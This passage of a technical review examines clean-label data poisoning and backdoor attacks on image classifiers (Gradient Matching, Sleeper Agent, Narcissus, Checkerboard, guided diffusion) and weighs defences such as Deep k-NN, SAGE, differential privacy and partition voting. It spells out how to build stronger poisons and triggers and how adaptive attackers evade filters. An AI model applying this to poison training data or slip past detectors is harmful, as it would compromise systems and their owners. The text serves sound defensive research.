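When a network is trained from scratch, some successes on low-EPA targets may be errors that a clean network would have made anyway. The transfer-learning test avoids this problem because Xu and colleagues kept only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Even among these, low-EPA targets were much easier to attack. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7% of low-EPA targets and 49.8% of high-EPA targets, while Feature Collision succeeded on 28.4% and 1.2%, respectively.

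A finished network's confidence cannot replace EPA for predicting how easily a target can be attacked. In one test, Xu and colleagues compared two groups of aeroplane images, both of which clean networks recognised with over 99% average confidence at the end of training. When Gradient Matching tried to get the aeroplanes classified as birds, it succeeded 46.8% of the time on the group with an average EPA of 0.996 and 90.5% of the time on the group with an average of 0.925.

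That steep change also helps explain why EPA predicts so little about attack success on ordinary targets. For 200 randomly chosen aeroplanes, it accounts for about 2% of the variation in Gradient Matching's success between targets, compared with 26% for Bullseye Polytope. Most photographs are easy targets for Gradient Matching, and EPA mainly identifies the few that clean networks almost never get wrong.

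Calculating EPA requires an image's correct label, which a defender may not have for new images. Xu and colleagues propose using the dominant prediction score instead, which is the share of the 4,000 predictions that goes to the most frequently predicted class. That class is correct for 99.55% of the fifth of test images with the highest scores, but for only 80.24% of the whole test set. The score's correlation with attack success was −0.390 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.095 for Gradient Matching. With 200 images, −0.095 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it hardly supports the researchers' claim that the score is a reliable substitute for EPA.

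Some test images remain harder to attack even with a much larger poison budget. For the ten images with the highest EPA, Gradient Matching's success rate was 64% with a budget of 1% (500 poisons) and 73% with a budget of 5% (2,500 poisons). For the ten with the lowest EPA, it reached 70% with 50 poisons.

### How much depends on the intended class

EPA is the same whichever class the attacker chooses, so it can't explain why the success rate varies between classes. Xu and colleagues use two further measures to predict which class is easiest to induce. One is the poisoning distance $\delta$ described earlier, the smallest step size at which a single step along the adversarial gradient makes a clean network output the intended class. The parameters move a distance of $\delta\|g\|$, where $g$ is the gradient, so this distance can differ between two targets with the same $\delta$.

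The other measure, $\tau$, starts from the parameters $w_p$ that this step reaches. For training to settle there, the poisons' gradients would have to cancel the average gradient of the clean images, $g_c(w_p)$. Each poison can contribute only a limited amount, so the share of poisons must be at least

$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\, g_c(w_p)\rangle}{C},\;0\right\}$$

where $C$ depends only on the number of classes. The bound comes from a 2023 theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu. It applies to one particular set of parameters, and other parameters that also misclassify the target might need fewer poisons. It therefore doesn't give the smallest budget that could work, though it may still help to rank targets.

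For each true class, the table shows the intended classes with the lowest and highest average success rates. The averages cover the 50 targets with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, excluding pairs of target and intended class that clean networks already confused.

| True class | Success, hardest and easiest intended class | $\delta$, hardest and easiest | $\tau$, hardest and easiest |
|---|---|---|---|
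| Aeroplane | 57%, 74% | 0.119, 0.105 | 0.24%, 0.19% |
| Car | 83%, 90% | 0.124, 0.112 | 0.17%, 0.10% |
| Bird | 60%, 84% | 0.114, 0.097 | 0.24%, 0.14% |
| Cat | 92%, 99% | 0.093, 0.095 | 0.05%, 0.04% |
| Deer | 86%, 99% | 0.123, 0.092 | 0.22%, 0.12% |
| Dog | 91%, 98% | 0.115, 0.102 | 0.10%, 0.25% |
| Frog | 83%, 98% | 0.137, 0.112 | 0.20%, 0.16% |
| Horse | 69%, 87% | 0.106, 0.137 | 0.08%, 0.12% |
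| Ship | 67%, 93% | 0.119, 0.085 | 0.34%, 0.23% |
| Truck | 80%, 95% | 0.125, 0.106 | 0.13%, 0.06% |

Both measures should be lower for the easier intended class. On average, each is lower for eight of the ten classes; the exceptions are cats and horses for $\delta$, and dogs and horses for $\tau$. But the values for individual photographs overlap heavily. For aeroplanes, the average $\delta$ differs by only 0.014 between the hardest and easiest intended classes, while the standard deviation is 0.042 for the hardest and 0.030 for the easiest. All the average values of $\tau$ are far below the 1% budget in these experiments, so meeting the bound doesn't guarantee success.

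The photograph usually matters more than the intended class. Success on aeroplanes varies by 17 points between the hardest and easiest intended classes, but the standard deviation between photographs is 42 points for the hardest class. Among attacks with similar EPA, $\delta$ and $\tau$ separate easier attacks from harder ones better than EPA does. For all nine intended classes, computing $\delta$ takes 1.3 seconds and computing $\tau$ takes about 30 seconds, whereas EPA requires training many networks.

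Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers report success on the hardest targets, because security depends on the worst case. But the hardest targets are the worst case for the attacker, not for the model's owner, who is most at risk from the easiest target because an attacker who is free to choose would pick it. Publishing the whole distribution of success across targets would be more useful than reporting either extreme, because it would cover both cases.

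### Sleeper Agent's uneven results

A backdoor's success rate is averaged over many photographs, but it still depends heavily on the pair of classes. Souri and colleagues acknowledge that Sleeper Agent redirects almost every patched image for some pairs and rarely works for others. They suggest that objects in some classes are so large that they dominate the picture even with a patch on it.

Results on CIFAR-10 varied widely around the average of 85.27%. Souri and colleagues report that most runs exceeded 95%, so the rest must have averaged below about 76%. In the 24 runs with randomly generated patches, the standard error of 5.8 points implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. An attacker targeting only one pair of classes therefore can't count on a result near the average.

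The spread also makes it hard to compare victim networks. Sleeper Agent did better on a ResNet-18 than on a VGG11 in the main experiment, at 85.27% against 75.15%, but it did better on the VGG11 in the comparison with the two older backdoors, at 86.60% against 78.84%. The averages in the main experiment have errors of more than five points, so these results don't show which network is easier to poison.

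## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Most published success rates for these attacks were measured on victims who train on every image they have collected. A more careful victim can filter the training set, change how the network trains, or repair the finished network and screen its inputs. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, point out that all these defences reduce accuracy. Filtering leaves fewer images to learn from, changing the training procedure gives up settings tuned for accuracy, and repairing the network may delete neurons it needs.

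They also point out that the victim can't tell whether a defence has worked, because these attacks barely change overall accuracy. The victim therefore has to choose the defence and its settings without knowing whether they work.

### Filtering by neighbours in feature space

Feature Collision, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope perturb images of ships so that their feature vectors lie among those of frogs. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) use this to detect the poisoned images. For each training image, the defender looks up the labels of the $k$ images with the closest feature vectors. If the image's label is not the most common one among them, the defender removes the image before training.

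The filter needs a large enough $k$, because a poison's nearest neighbours can include other poisons with the same label. Suppose five poisons labelled "ship" surround a frog. Each has up to four other poisons among its neighbours, so with $k=5$ the vote could be four "ship" to one "frog", and the filter would keep the poison. With $k=9$, at least five neighbours are not poisons, and if those are frogs, the filter removes the poison. Peri and colleagues recommend setting $k$ to more than twice the number of poisons.

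The defender doesn't know that number, but choosing a larger $k$ than necessary does little harm. Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of images in the largest class. Accuracy fell sharply only when $k$ exceeded about four times the size of that class, because clean images then had too many neighbours from other classes.

With $k=50$, the filter found all 510 poisons in 102 sets made with Convex Polytope and removed 4.3% of the clean images. Accuracy was 93.9%, about the same as without a defence. Against Feature Collision, the filter found 799 of 800 poisons. Both tests included only poison sets that had worked on an undefended network.

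A simpler filter averages each class's feature vectors to find its centroid, then removes the fixed share of images farthest from it. Bullseye Polytope tested both filters on its usual fine-tuning set of 500 images, 50 per class. The table shows attack success rates against linear transfer learning.

| Poisons | Filter | Images removed | Bullseye Polytope | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
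| 5 | None | 0 | 42.5% | 37.25% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, $k=1$ | 36 | 20.5% | 6.75% |
| 5 | Deep k-NN, $k=10$ | 26 | 0% | 0.25% |
| 5 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 50 | 0.25% | 0.75% |
| 10 | None | 0 | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, $k=10$ | 28 | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 10 | Deep k-NN, $k=22$ | 31 | 0.25% | 0% |
| 10 | Centroid, 10% of each class | 50 | 37.5% | 21.5% |
| 10 | Centroid, 20% of each class | 100 | 0.25% | 0% |

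The results closely fit the rule for choosing $k$. Attacks with five poisons fail completely at $k=10$, and stopping ten poisons requires a $k$ of about 22. Bullseye Polytope holds up better than Convex Polytope when $k$ is too small, probably because only the average of its poisons has to match the target, so individual poisons can stay farther from the frogs.

Deep k-NN is also imprecise. At $k=10$, about 21 of the 26 images it removed were clean. Those clean images made up 4% of the fine-tuning set, which most victims could do without.

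The centroid filter works poorly when poisons make up much of their class. With 25 poisons among the 50 ships, removing 40% of the whole dataset lowered Bullseye Polytope's success rate only from 75% to 70%. The poisons pull the centroid toward themselves, so the filter removes many clean ships instead. It also removes clean frogs, which might have kept the target on the correct side of the boundary.

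Deep k-NN fails when the poisons outnumber the clean images of the target's true class (here, frogs), because no choice of $k$ then gives the frogs a majority around the target. Bullseye Polytope reports that most poisons passed the filter in this case. Peri and colleagues saw a milder form of this failure when they reduced the number of frogs to less than about 70% of the size of the other classes. Copying the remaining frogs until the classes were equal in size restored a nearly perfect defence.

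Copying can't help if the target belongs to none of the classes. When Bullseye Polytope used photographs of flowers as targets, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time against Deep k-NN with $k=50$. Stopping it completely required a $k$ above 150 and removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. Flowers form no cluster in this dataset, so the poisons around a flower aren't outvoted by a large group of correctly labeled neighbours.

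### Filtering Gradient Matching poisons

Gradient Matching doesn't require the poisons to approach the target in feature space. When its developers plotted the features of a poisoned CIFAR-10 class, the poisons were spread out like the clean images. An outlier filter at its 10% setting removed 248 poisons and 252 clean images, a result they call almost random guessing.

That description fits if the filter test used the same 4% budget as the plot. Then 2,000 of the 5,000 images in the class were poisons, and removing 500 images of the class at random would have caught about 200 of them. With a 1% budget, random removal would have caught only about 50, and catching 248 would be a respectable result.

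A defender can instead look for anomalies in the training images' gradients. EPIC, which Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman introduced in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), groups images by their gradients and drops the isolated ones. It does this during training, so it needs no clean reference data. Poisons should stand out because shifting an image's gradient toward the attacker's goal separates it from the gradients of other images in its class. In a test against Bullseye Polytope on TinyImageNet, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate to 0%, with a model accuracy of 57.5%.

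SAGE, the 2026 defence by Han and colleagues, starts from a few images that an expert has checked. In the standard test, the defender has two confirmed clean images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, converts every image into a feature vector. The defender then calculates a score for each remaining training image $i$:

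$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

The sums run over the 22 checked images. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar images dominate the score. The defender removes every image with a score of at least 0.5.

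Suppose an image has similarity $a$ to both poisons and $b$ to all 20 clean images. The defender removes it if $2e^{\tau a}\ge 20e^{\tau b}$, or

$$a-b \ge \frac{\ln 10}{\tau}$$

With $\tau=13$, the gap has to be about 0.18. The paper's appendix also lists $\tau=3.5$ for what appears to be the same configuration, which would require a gap of 0.65. In either case, the detector has no parameters fitted to the 22 checked images, so it can't overfit them.

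Han and colleagues compared SAGE with several other filters, using 500 poisons and 20 trials per attack. One of them, Meta-Sift, ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and they removed the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. The table shows the results at a perturbation bound of 16.

| Filter | Bullseye Polytope: success | Bullseye Polytope: poisons among images removed | Gradient Matching: success | Gradient Matching: poisons among images removed | Gradient Matching: clean accuracy |
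|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 95% | – | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 0% | 176 of 363 | 10% | 39 of 225 | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 35% | 84 of 1,000 | 40% | 51 of 1,000 | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 15% | 481 of 9,237 | 5% | 60 of 20,174 | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 0% | 496 of 832 | 5% | 480 of 897 | 89.9% |

SAGE catches far more Gradient Matching poisons than the other defences. EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but caught only 60 poisons, whereas removing the same share at random would have caught about 200. Gradient Matching gives its poisons a common gradient direction, which may make them less isolated than ordinary images.

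The success rates for Gradient Matching are harder to believe. Deep k-NN removed only 225 training images, less than half a per cent of the total, and left 461 of the 500 poisons in place, but the success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Losing 39 poisons should not cause such a large drop, since the attack still worked on ImageNet when half of the training data was missing. Accuracy also fell by almost five percentage points, far more than the loss of 225 images could explain. It fell by a similar amount with Meta-Sift.

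The networks trained after filtering were therefore probably trained differently from the undefended ones, which may explain part of the drop in attack success. SAGE's result is more credible than the others because it left only about 20 poisons in the training set. For Bullseye Polytope, whose victims train only a linear classifier, accuracy barely changed under most of the filters.

In the 2026 test, Deep k-NN caught only 34 of 500 Feature Collision poisons at a bound of 8, whereas Peri and colleagues reported near-perfect detection. Peri and colleagues started from base images that contained a faint copy of the target and tested only successful sets, which probably lay closer to the target. In the 2026 test, Feature Collision succeeded in just 15% of trials even without a defence, so many of its poisons may never have come close to the target.

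On TinyImageNet, Han and colleagues could not reproduce EPIC's success against Bullseye Polytope. The attack succeeded in 30% of trials with or without EPIC, which removed 40% of the images and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. SAGE caught about half of the 250 poisons and reduced the success rate to 10% without losing accuracy. That is two successes in 20 trials instead of six, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

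### What it takes to find two poisons

Training SAGE's feature network takes about half an hour, and checking 50,000 images takes four minutes. Most of the effort goes into confirming the first two poisons.

If 1% of the training images are poisons, someone checking images at random has to examine 200 on average to find two, assuming they recognise every poison they see. But Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. At that rate, finding two would mean examining more than 1,400 images on average, and ten times as many if the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the dataset. Han and colleagues therefore assume slow, forensic inspection rather than a quick look.

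The checked clean images also have to cover all the classes. When Han and colleagues drew them at random without balancing the classes, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find most of the others. It also removed 1,500–2,200 clean images, compared with about 200 when the classes were balanced. They did not test what happens when the supposedly clean set contains a poison, but they cite earlier work in which one poison among 100 trusted images made a different detector perform worse than the random baseline.

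SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors whose poisons contain a trigger. It lowered their success rates from 90–94% to 13–46%, and accuracy was 93–95%. Another filter, FLARE, lowered the success rates to 5–10%, but accuracy fell to 46–55%. Sleeper Agent was not among the four attacks, so it is unclear how well SAGE finds poisons that create a backdoor without containing its trigger.

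### Training that dampens the poisons

A defender who can't identify the poisons can limit what any single image does to the network. Differentially private training does this at every step. With $g_i$ for the gradient of image $i$, $B$ for the batch size and $C$ for a maximum length, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\alpha}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\text{noise}\right)$$

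The fraction shortens any gradient longer than $C$, and the random noise hides what remains of each image's contribution. The shortening should work particularly well against Sleeper Agent, because its attacker picks images with long gradients. But according to research that Geiping and colleagues cite, the noise matters more for robustness than the shortening.

Differential privacy gives a much weaker mathematical guarantee against many poisons than against one. In its simplest form, it ensures that changing one training image changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ measures how much the training reveals. For 500 changed images, the limit is $e^{500\eta}$. Even with $\eta=0.1$, that is $e^{50}$, which is too large to rule out anything in practice. Only experiments can therefore show whether differential privacy protects against an attacker who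 poisons 1% of the training images.

The noise does protect against poisoning, but it also lowers accuracy because it interferes with learning from clean images. In Gradient Matching's tests of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, pushing the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

Adversarial training alters the images in each batch to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the altered versions. This makes the network less sensitive to small pixel changes, which poisons also rely on. Peri and colleagues found that it stopped 98.6% of otherwise successful Convex Polytope attacks, but accuracy averaged 85.2%, compared with 94% for normal training. They recommend their filter for victims who don't also need protection against altered test images.

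Geiping and Fowl, who had helped to develop Gradient Matching, and their colleagues adapted adversarial training to poisoning. Their defence makes new poisons throughout training and teaches the network to classify the targets correctly anyway. For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. It randomly divides the batch into images to poison and images to use as targets.
2. It picks the most common label among the images to poison as the intended class.
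3. It takes five steps of Gradient Matching on these images, aligning their gradient with that of the targets under the intended label.
4. It puts both groups back together with their original, correct labels and takes a normal training step.

Every batch contains poisons that push the network toward misclassifying certain target images, along with those target images and their true labels. To keep its loss low, the network must fit the poisons without changing its predictions for the targets.

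The defender doesn't know the real target, so the program uses random images in its place. But it can compute the poisons on the network being trained, whereas a real attacker has to use a surrogate, so five steps are enough where the attacker takes 250. Those five steps still require differentiating twice for every batch, so training must take several times as much computation. The defender also has to choose a perturbation bound in advance.

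Geiping and colleagues report that their method balances robustness and accuracy better than differentially private training or ordinary adversarial training. They also use it to explain why some data augmentation protects against poisoning. Mixup, for example, trains a network on blends of two images. Their method amounts to mixup if the attack it defends against lays a faint copy of the target over each poison. Mixup takes much less computation than generating poisons, but it prepares the network for a much cruder attack than Gradient Matching.

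### Sleeper Agent against nine defences

Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent against several kinds of defence. All the victims in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the poisons had a perturbation bound of 16.

| Defence | What it acts on | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.27% | 92.31% |
| Spectral signatures | Training set | 37.17% | 89.94% |
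| Activation clustering | Training set | 15.17% | 72.38% |
| Differentially private training | Training | 13.14% | 70.00% |
| Mixup | Training | 69.75% | 91.32% |
| Adversarial training, bound of 4 | Training | 52.83% | 88.63% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 5 epochs of unlearning | Training | 70.72% | 87.53% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning, 20 epochs of unlearning | Training | 59.51% | 64.55% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, threshold 0.05 | Finished network | 51.03% | 80.05% |
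| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, threshold 0.10 | Finished network | 27.87% | 71.75% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning, threshold 0.20 | Finished network | 3.35% | 16.56% |
| STRIP | Test images | 62.68% | 92.23% |

Both filters at the top need a network already trained on the poisoned data. The defender uses its features to decide which images to remove, then trains a second network on the rest. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which the feature vectors vary and removes the images that stand out along it. Activation clustering splits each class's feature vectors into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned. A clean class split in two also has a smaller group, which probably explains why this filter lowers accuracy by 20 points.

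Anti-Backdoor Learning is meant to identify the poisoned images and then make the network unlearn them. Twenty epochs of unlearning lowered accuracy by nearly 28 points but left the attack's success rate at almost 60%. The method relies on backdoor images being unusually easy to learn, which is true when they contain a conspicuous trigger. Sleeper Agent's poisoned images contain no trigger, and the attacker selects images with large gradients, which tend to be hard to learn. The network may therefore have been unlearning mostly clean images.

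Adversarial Neuron Pruning removes neurons that appear to carry the backdoor. At a threshold of 0.20, it almost eliminates the attack, but the network then classifies only 17% of clean images correctly, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. No threshold both removes the backdoor and leaves a useful classifier.

STRIP screens the network's inputs without changing the network. It lays other images over each test image and checks how much the predictions vary. A strong trigger tends to produce the same prediction whatever is laid over it, so STRIP rejects inputs whose predictions vary too little. It caught some of the patched images, but about 63% passed the check and received the class the attacker intended.

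The ninth defence, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify images as a given class, and repeats this for every class. A class that needs an unusually small pattern may have a backdoor. In Souri and colleagues' tests, Neural Cleanse never flagged the backdoored class, so the attack's success rate remained at 85.27%.

Souri and colleagues conclude that the defences either don't reliably stop the attack or reduce accuracy too much. That seems too harsh on spectral signatures, which more than halved the attack's success rate, to 37.17%, while lowering accuracy by 2.4 points, although that success rate has a standard error of about ten points. Still, an attacker with a working trigger can try again with another photograph, so a backdoor that works a third of the time is still a serious problem.

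### Attackers who know about the defence

In most of these tests, the attacker made the poisons without knowing that the victim would use a defence. Bullseye Polytope states this assumption for both of the filters it tests, and Sleeper Agent tests its filters on poisons made in the usual way. An attacker who expects a particular defence can often plan around it.

For Deep k-NN, the table of filter results already contains one simple plan. If the attacker expects $k=10$, making ten poisons instead of five raises Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 0% to 26.5%, with almost no extra computation. A more general approach works in principle against any filter that assigns each image an anomaly score $A$. The attacker adds the score to their own objective:

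$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathcal{B}(\delta,\theta)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{P}A(x_i+\delta_i)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much alignment the attacker gives up to make the poisons look normal. Geiping and colleagues cite earlier attacks that defeated filters this way. They also describe how an attacker can get around repairs by making the network's activations on poisons resemble those on clean images.

SAGE makes such an attack harder, because the attacker doesn't know which images the expert will check and may not have the feature network. But it relies on the poisons resembling one another. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poisons more diverse, though somewhat less effective, and that keeping the checked images secret would not prevent this. They did not test this attack or any other designed to evade SAGE.

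Changing the training procedure doesn't guarantee safety either. Random crops and flips cut Gradient Matching's success rate to about a third, but the attacker restored most of it by applying them too. Geiping and colleagues report that attackers have adapted to differentially private training similarly, by modifying the gradients while making the poison just as the victim does during training.

Geiping and colleagues designed their own defence with adaptive attacks in mind. During training, it simulates an attacker who knows the architecture, the training settings and the defence, but not the random choices made during training. They report that the defence withstands adaptive attacks, unlike the filters tested here. However, this evidence comes from the defence's designers, and experiments can cover only the adaptations that someone has thought of.

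### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A defender can avoid this race by proving that no set of poisons below a certain size can change a prediction, whatever the attacker knows. Geiping and colleagues credit Levine and Feizi with a method that gives this guarantee by majority vote. The defender divides the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each, and outputs the class that most networks predict.

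Suppose the defender divides CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of 200 images and trains one network on each part. The defender fixes the random choices used in training in advance, so each network depends only on its own part. Without poisoning, 140 networks classify a photograph as a frog, 60 as a ship, and 50 as something else.

If an image's part doesn't depend on its pixels, altering the image can affect only one network. At worst, that network changes its vote from "frog" to "ship", which reduces the lead by two. The attacker does best by putting each poison in a different part:

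| Poisons | Votes for "frog" | Votes for "ship" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 60 | Frog |
| 20 | 120 | 80 | Frog |
| 39 | 101 | 99 | Frog |
| 40 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 41 | 99 | 101 | Ship |

Thirty-nine poisons can't change the result, however cleverly the attacker makes them. In general, if the winning class leads by $d$ votes, the prediction is safe from any $m$ poisons with

$$m<\frac{d}{2}$$

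If the defender assigns images to parts by their pixel values, altering an image could move it from one part to another and affect two networks. The guarantee would then cover only half as many poisons.

The same calculation applies to a backdoor. The defender counts the votes for a photograph with the patch on it, and fewer than $d/2$ poisons cannot overturn that result. The guarantee covers only the effect of the poisons. If the patch covers so much of a dog that networks trained on clean data misclassify it, the vote will be wrong without any poisoning.

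Thirty-nine images are 0.08% of CIFAR-10, well below the 500 that Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent usually alter. Guaranteeing a prediction against 500 poisons would require the winning class to lead by at least 1,001 votes. Even if every network agreed, the defender would need 1,001 networks, each trained on about 50 images, or five per class. Networks trained on so little data would make many mistakes and rarely agree.

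Training all the networks takes about as much computation as training one on the full dataset for the same number of epochs, because each network processes only a small part of the data. But every prediction requires running all of them. The lower accuracy also affects all images, including the vast majority that no one is trying to attack.

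## Do later clean-label attacks on images do better with less?

Later attacks have succeeded with 50 poisons or fewer, instead of the 500 that Gradient Matching and Sleeper Agent usually place in CIFAR-10. Guided diffusion does this by starting from better base images, and Narcissus and Checkerboard by designing the trigger. Narcissus and Checkerboard also need less data than Sleeper Agent, but the attacker can't freely choose the trigger, and it appears faintly in the training images.

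### Guided diffusion: base images made for the attack

Gradient Matching perturbs ordinary images of the intended class, and Sleeper Agent picks the ones with the largest gradients. Both are limited to existing images. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generate the base images instead.

They use a diffusion model, a network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At step $t$, the model estimates the noise $\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$. This also gives an estimate of the finished image:

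$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

where $a_t$ sets how much of the image and how much noise $x_t$ contains. The attacker computes a loss $\ell$ on this estimate with a surrogate classifier and adjusts the noise estimate accordingly:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(x_t,t)+s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(\hat x_0)$$

Removing the adjusted noise also lowers the loss, and $s(t)$ controls how strong this effect is. The loss has two parts. The first is the classifier's ordinary loss for the intended class, which keeps the image recognisable as, say, a bird. The second is the objective of Gradient Matching or Sleeper Agent, which has a much smaller weight and steers the image toward a bird whose training gradient helps the attacker. If the second part had too much weight, the image could stop looking like a bird. Even at a low weight, the generated images take on the colours of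 the target.

The attacker generates more base images than the budget allows, runs the usual attack on them within the usual perturbation bound, and keeps the poisons with the lowest loss. These poisons replace randomly chosen training images of the intended class. The table shows success rates for ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch, with a perturbation bound of 16. "Original attack" means Gradient Matching for the triggerless goal and Sleeper Agent for the backdoor.

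| Dataset and goal | Poisons | Original attack | With guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, triggerless | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, triggerless | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 25 | 13.44% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 50 | 29.11% | 47.71% |
| ImageNet, triggerless | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| ImageNet, triggerless | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| ImageNet, backdoor | 100 | 3.50% | 14.00% |

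As with Sleeper Agent, no training image contains the backdoor's trigger. The Hidden Trigger attack had a success rate of only 1.09% with 25 poisons and 1.27% with 50 in the same CIFAR-10 test, but it was designed for victims who fine-tune a pretrained network. When the victim fine-tuned, generated base images raised the attack's success rate from 1.54% to 17.58% with 50 poisons.

Each rate is an average over only ten randomly drawn cases. If each case gave one independent result, a difference as large as the one between 20% and 70% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The rows together are stronger evidence, because guided diffusion did better in every one. The Sleeper Agent baseline also looks sound, since 29.11% is close to the 24.71% that the Sleeper Agent paper reported with 50 poisons.

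The Gradient Matching baseline may be a little low. With the same number of poisons, Xu and colleagues measured success rates of 26% on hard targets and 66% on easy ones. Choosing an easy target may therefore help an attacker about as much as generating better base images.

The perturbation bound is also less restrictive here because it is measured from a generated image that the attacker has already shaped. The poison can therefore differ from every real photograph by far more than 16. Souri and colleagues asked people to sort 500 generated base images and 500 real CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes. The participants correctly classified 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but the participants saw the base images before the final perturbation and were not asked whether any looked suspicious.

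Guided diffusion reduces the number of poisons an attacker needs, but not the data or computation. The attacker needs a diffusion model trained on images like the victim's, and training one normally takes all or much of the training set. Such models were available to download for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but an attacker couldn't download one for a private dataset. That attacker would also need enough computation to generate many images that the filter then discards.

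The gain shrinks when the victim's architecture is unlike the surrogate's. With 50 backdoor poisons made on a ResNet-18, guided diffusion raised the success rate from 15.74% to 39.64% on a ResNet-34, but only from 9.20% to 13.24% on a MobileNet-V2 and from 11.20% to 12.62% on a VGG11.

### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the intended class

Sleeper Agent's attacker trains a surrogate on images of every class, which is unrealistic for someone who supplies only part of the dataset. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a face recognition system trained on photographs from many users. A malicious user can alter their own photographs but has no access to anyone else's, and may not know who else is in the dataset.

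Narcissus optimizes its trigger rather than choosing it arbitrarily. A coloured patch has nothing to do with cats, so it takes many poisons to make a network associate the two. The Narcissus trigger is a pattern that moves images toward the inside of the intended class, as a surrogate model represents that class. It contains features that a network would learn for the class anyway, so the poisons only have to strengthen the connection. The attacker adds the pattern to some images of the intended class without changing their labels, and later adds it to a test image of any other class.

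Zeng and colleagues say the attack needs only training data from the intended class, but they also assume the attacker has related public images from other classes, such as faces of people who are not in the victim's dataset. Such images are easy to find for faces or animals but could be scarce for a specialised industrial task.

On TinyImageNet, Narcissus altered 0.05% of the training set and caused 85.81% of triggered test images from all other classes to be classified as the intended class. Earlier clean-label attacks reached at most 1.72% at the same poisoning rate, even though their attackers had the full training data. That rate amounts to only 50 of the 100,000 training images, but 50 is a tenth of the images in one class. The researchers also put the trigger on physical objects, which they describe as a first for clean-label backdoors.

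### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2026) use neither a surrogate nor optimization. They use general properties of photographs to work out which faint pattern would make it easiest for a linear classifier to tell poisoned images from clean ones.

Let $x$ be a clean image, $\delta$ a pattern with entries between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ its strength, so that the poisoned image is $x+\alpha\delta$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ reduces every image to one number. The Fisher discriminant ratio measures how well that number separates the two groups, by dividing the squared difference between their means by the sum of their variances. Adding a fixed pattern shifts the mean by $\alpha\delta$ and leaves the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ unchanged, so

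$$J(w)=\frac{\alpha^2\,(w^\top\delta)^2}{2\,w^\top\Sigma\, w}$$

The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and they give

$$J_{\max}=\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This ratio is large when the pattern changes images in a way that photographs rarely vary. For example, if two neighbouring pixel values each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, their sum has a variance of 3.8 and their difference has a variance of 0.2. Raising both values by 1 shifts the sum by 2, for a ratio of $4/(2\times 3.8)\approx 0.53$. Raising one and lowering the other by 1 shifts the difference by 2, for a ratio of $4/(2\times 0.2)=10$. The same amount of change is 19 times as easy to detect when it goes against the usual similarity of neighbouring pixels.

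To avoid estimating $\Sigma$ from data, Yang and colleagues assume that this similarity is what matters. They also use the same pattern $g$ in all three colour channels, because they expect the first layers of a network to respond more strongly to brightness than to colour. The problem then becomes

$$\max_{g_i\in[-1,1]}\;\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2$$

where neighbours are pixels next to each other horizontally or vertically. No term can exceed 4, and a term reaches 4 only if one pixel has the value 1 and the other −1. A chessboard pattern achieves this for all neighbours at once:

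$$g_{u,v}=(-1)^{u+v}$$

At a bound of 10, the attacker adds 10 to each "white" pixel of the checkerboard and subtracts 10 from each "black" one. Cropping or mirroring the pattern gives another checkerboard, perhaps with the signs swapped. This probably helps it keep working under the augmentation that weakens a patch fixed in one corner.

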